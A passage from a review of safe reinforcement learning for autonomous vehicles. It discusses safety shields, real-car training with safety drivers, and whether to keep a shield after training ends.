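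The experiment only partly supports the title's claim of a way around the gap between simulator and reality. The two policies were trained with different rewards as well as in different places, and the supervised one was also faster and smoother in the simulator, so some of its advantage came from the supervisor and the simpler reward. Its path also had more than twice as much total curvature on the real track as in the simulator, so the gap remained. The most important result for shields is the crash-free training, which doesn't depend on comparing the two policies.

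The task was also undemanding because the car drove alone at a fixed low speed, so the supervisor could ignore tyre slip and braking. *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (2024), a survey of this type of racing, identifies accurately separating safe from unsafe actions as a challenge for high-performance cars. Evans and colleagues leave high speeds to future work.

#### Full-size vehicles with a safety driver

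*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes the first use of deep reinforcement learning to drive a real car. The car was a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric vehicle weighing 500 kg, and it drove on 250 m of road. The network started with random weights, received images from one camera, and controlled the steering and the target speed. When the car left its lane and couldn't recover, a safety driver took over and the episode ended. The reward was the distance driven before the safety driver took over. The car learned to follow the lane within a few episodes.

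The team had first used a simulator to choose the training settings, though not to train the network that drove the car. Two details of the procedure would help any similar project. The random exploration had to be smooth enough for the safety driver to anticipate, which limited how varied it could be. The program also had an "undo" command that removed an episode and restored the network to its earlier state. The safety driver used it when an episode ended for a reason other than bad driving, most often because another road user needed the road.

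In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a vehicle among pedestrians, cyclists and cars on the campus of Tianjin University. A driver could take over at any time with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. The learner received no reward from the environment. As in the earlier human-guided methods, it learned to value the driver's actions and to avoid its own actions that the driver had overruled. Training took 100,000 decisions at ten per second, or nearly three hours of driving.

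The driver intervened constantly during the first 10,000 decisions, then less and less until about 40,000. At around 50,000 the traffic became more complicated, and the takeover rate jumped. It fell again by 60,000, and by 80,000 the vehicle completed the route alone. The jump is an example of how new conditions appear in a log. A designer who had stopped at 40,000 would have seen the takeover rate falling, but the vehicle couldn't yet cope with cyclists.

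Afterwards the vehicle drove a second route that it hadn't trained on. Li and colleagues describe manoeuvres there, such as passing a parked vehicle and crossing a busy junction, but don't report the number of test drives, takeovers or kilometres driven. The trial shows that training on a real vehicle is feasible with an attentive driver, but not how often that vehicle would crash without one.

None of these three experiments tested a full-size car in traffic with an automatic shield. The small car had a shield but did not drive in traffic, while the campus vehicle drove in traffic and relied on a person for safety. A first trial combining traffic and a shield would probably still need a driver to take over when the shield failed to act. Each takeover would then point to a situation that the shield had missed.

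### Keeping or removing the shield after training

Evans and colleagues removed their supervisor to test what the policy had learned, and Zoon did the same in CARLA, where the cars trained with fabricated experiences had no collisions. This is a good way to test learning, but doing well without a shield doesn't justify driving without one. In simulated races on four tracks, the policies that Evans and colleagues had trained under supervision did better than ordinary ones when driving alone, but they still crashed in about 5% of laps on the Monaco track.

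Nageshrao and colleagues at Ford kept the safety check after training, arguing that a trained network can still occasionally pick an unsafe action and that the road will differ from the training environment. Continuing to train the network on actions the check had overruled made interventions rarer but never eliminated them. They suggest collecting data for this training from many vehicles at once.

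Rare interventions can still matter a great deal. Suppose the shield overrules one action in 10,000. With a decision every 1.5 s, that is about one intervention every four hours of driving. If nine out of ten interventions are false alarms and the tenth prevents a crash, removing the shield would cause a crash about every 42 hours of driving.

Settling the question therefore requires knowing why the shield intervened, not just how often. In a simulator, an engineer can replay each intervention with the shield switched off. If the overruled actions mostly lead to crashes, the shield is still needed. If they turn out harmless, the checker is probably too strict, and adjusting it is better than removing it. Even a long replay without crashes leaves rare dangers untested, as does a short test without collisions.

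Each update from continued training produces a new policy, so test drives with the old policy don't provide direct evidence about the new one. A manufacturer that retrains a fleet every month would have to test each new version before switching off its shield. With the shield on, the safety argument depends on the checker and the fallback, which stay the same while the policy changes. Any change to the car itself, such as different tyres or a slower sensor, affects that argument directly and requires new measurements before the car drives again.
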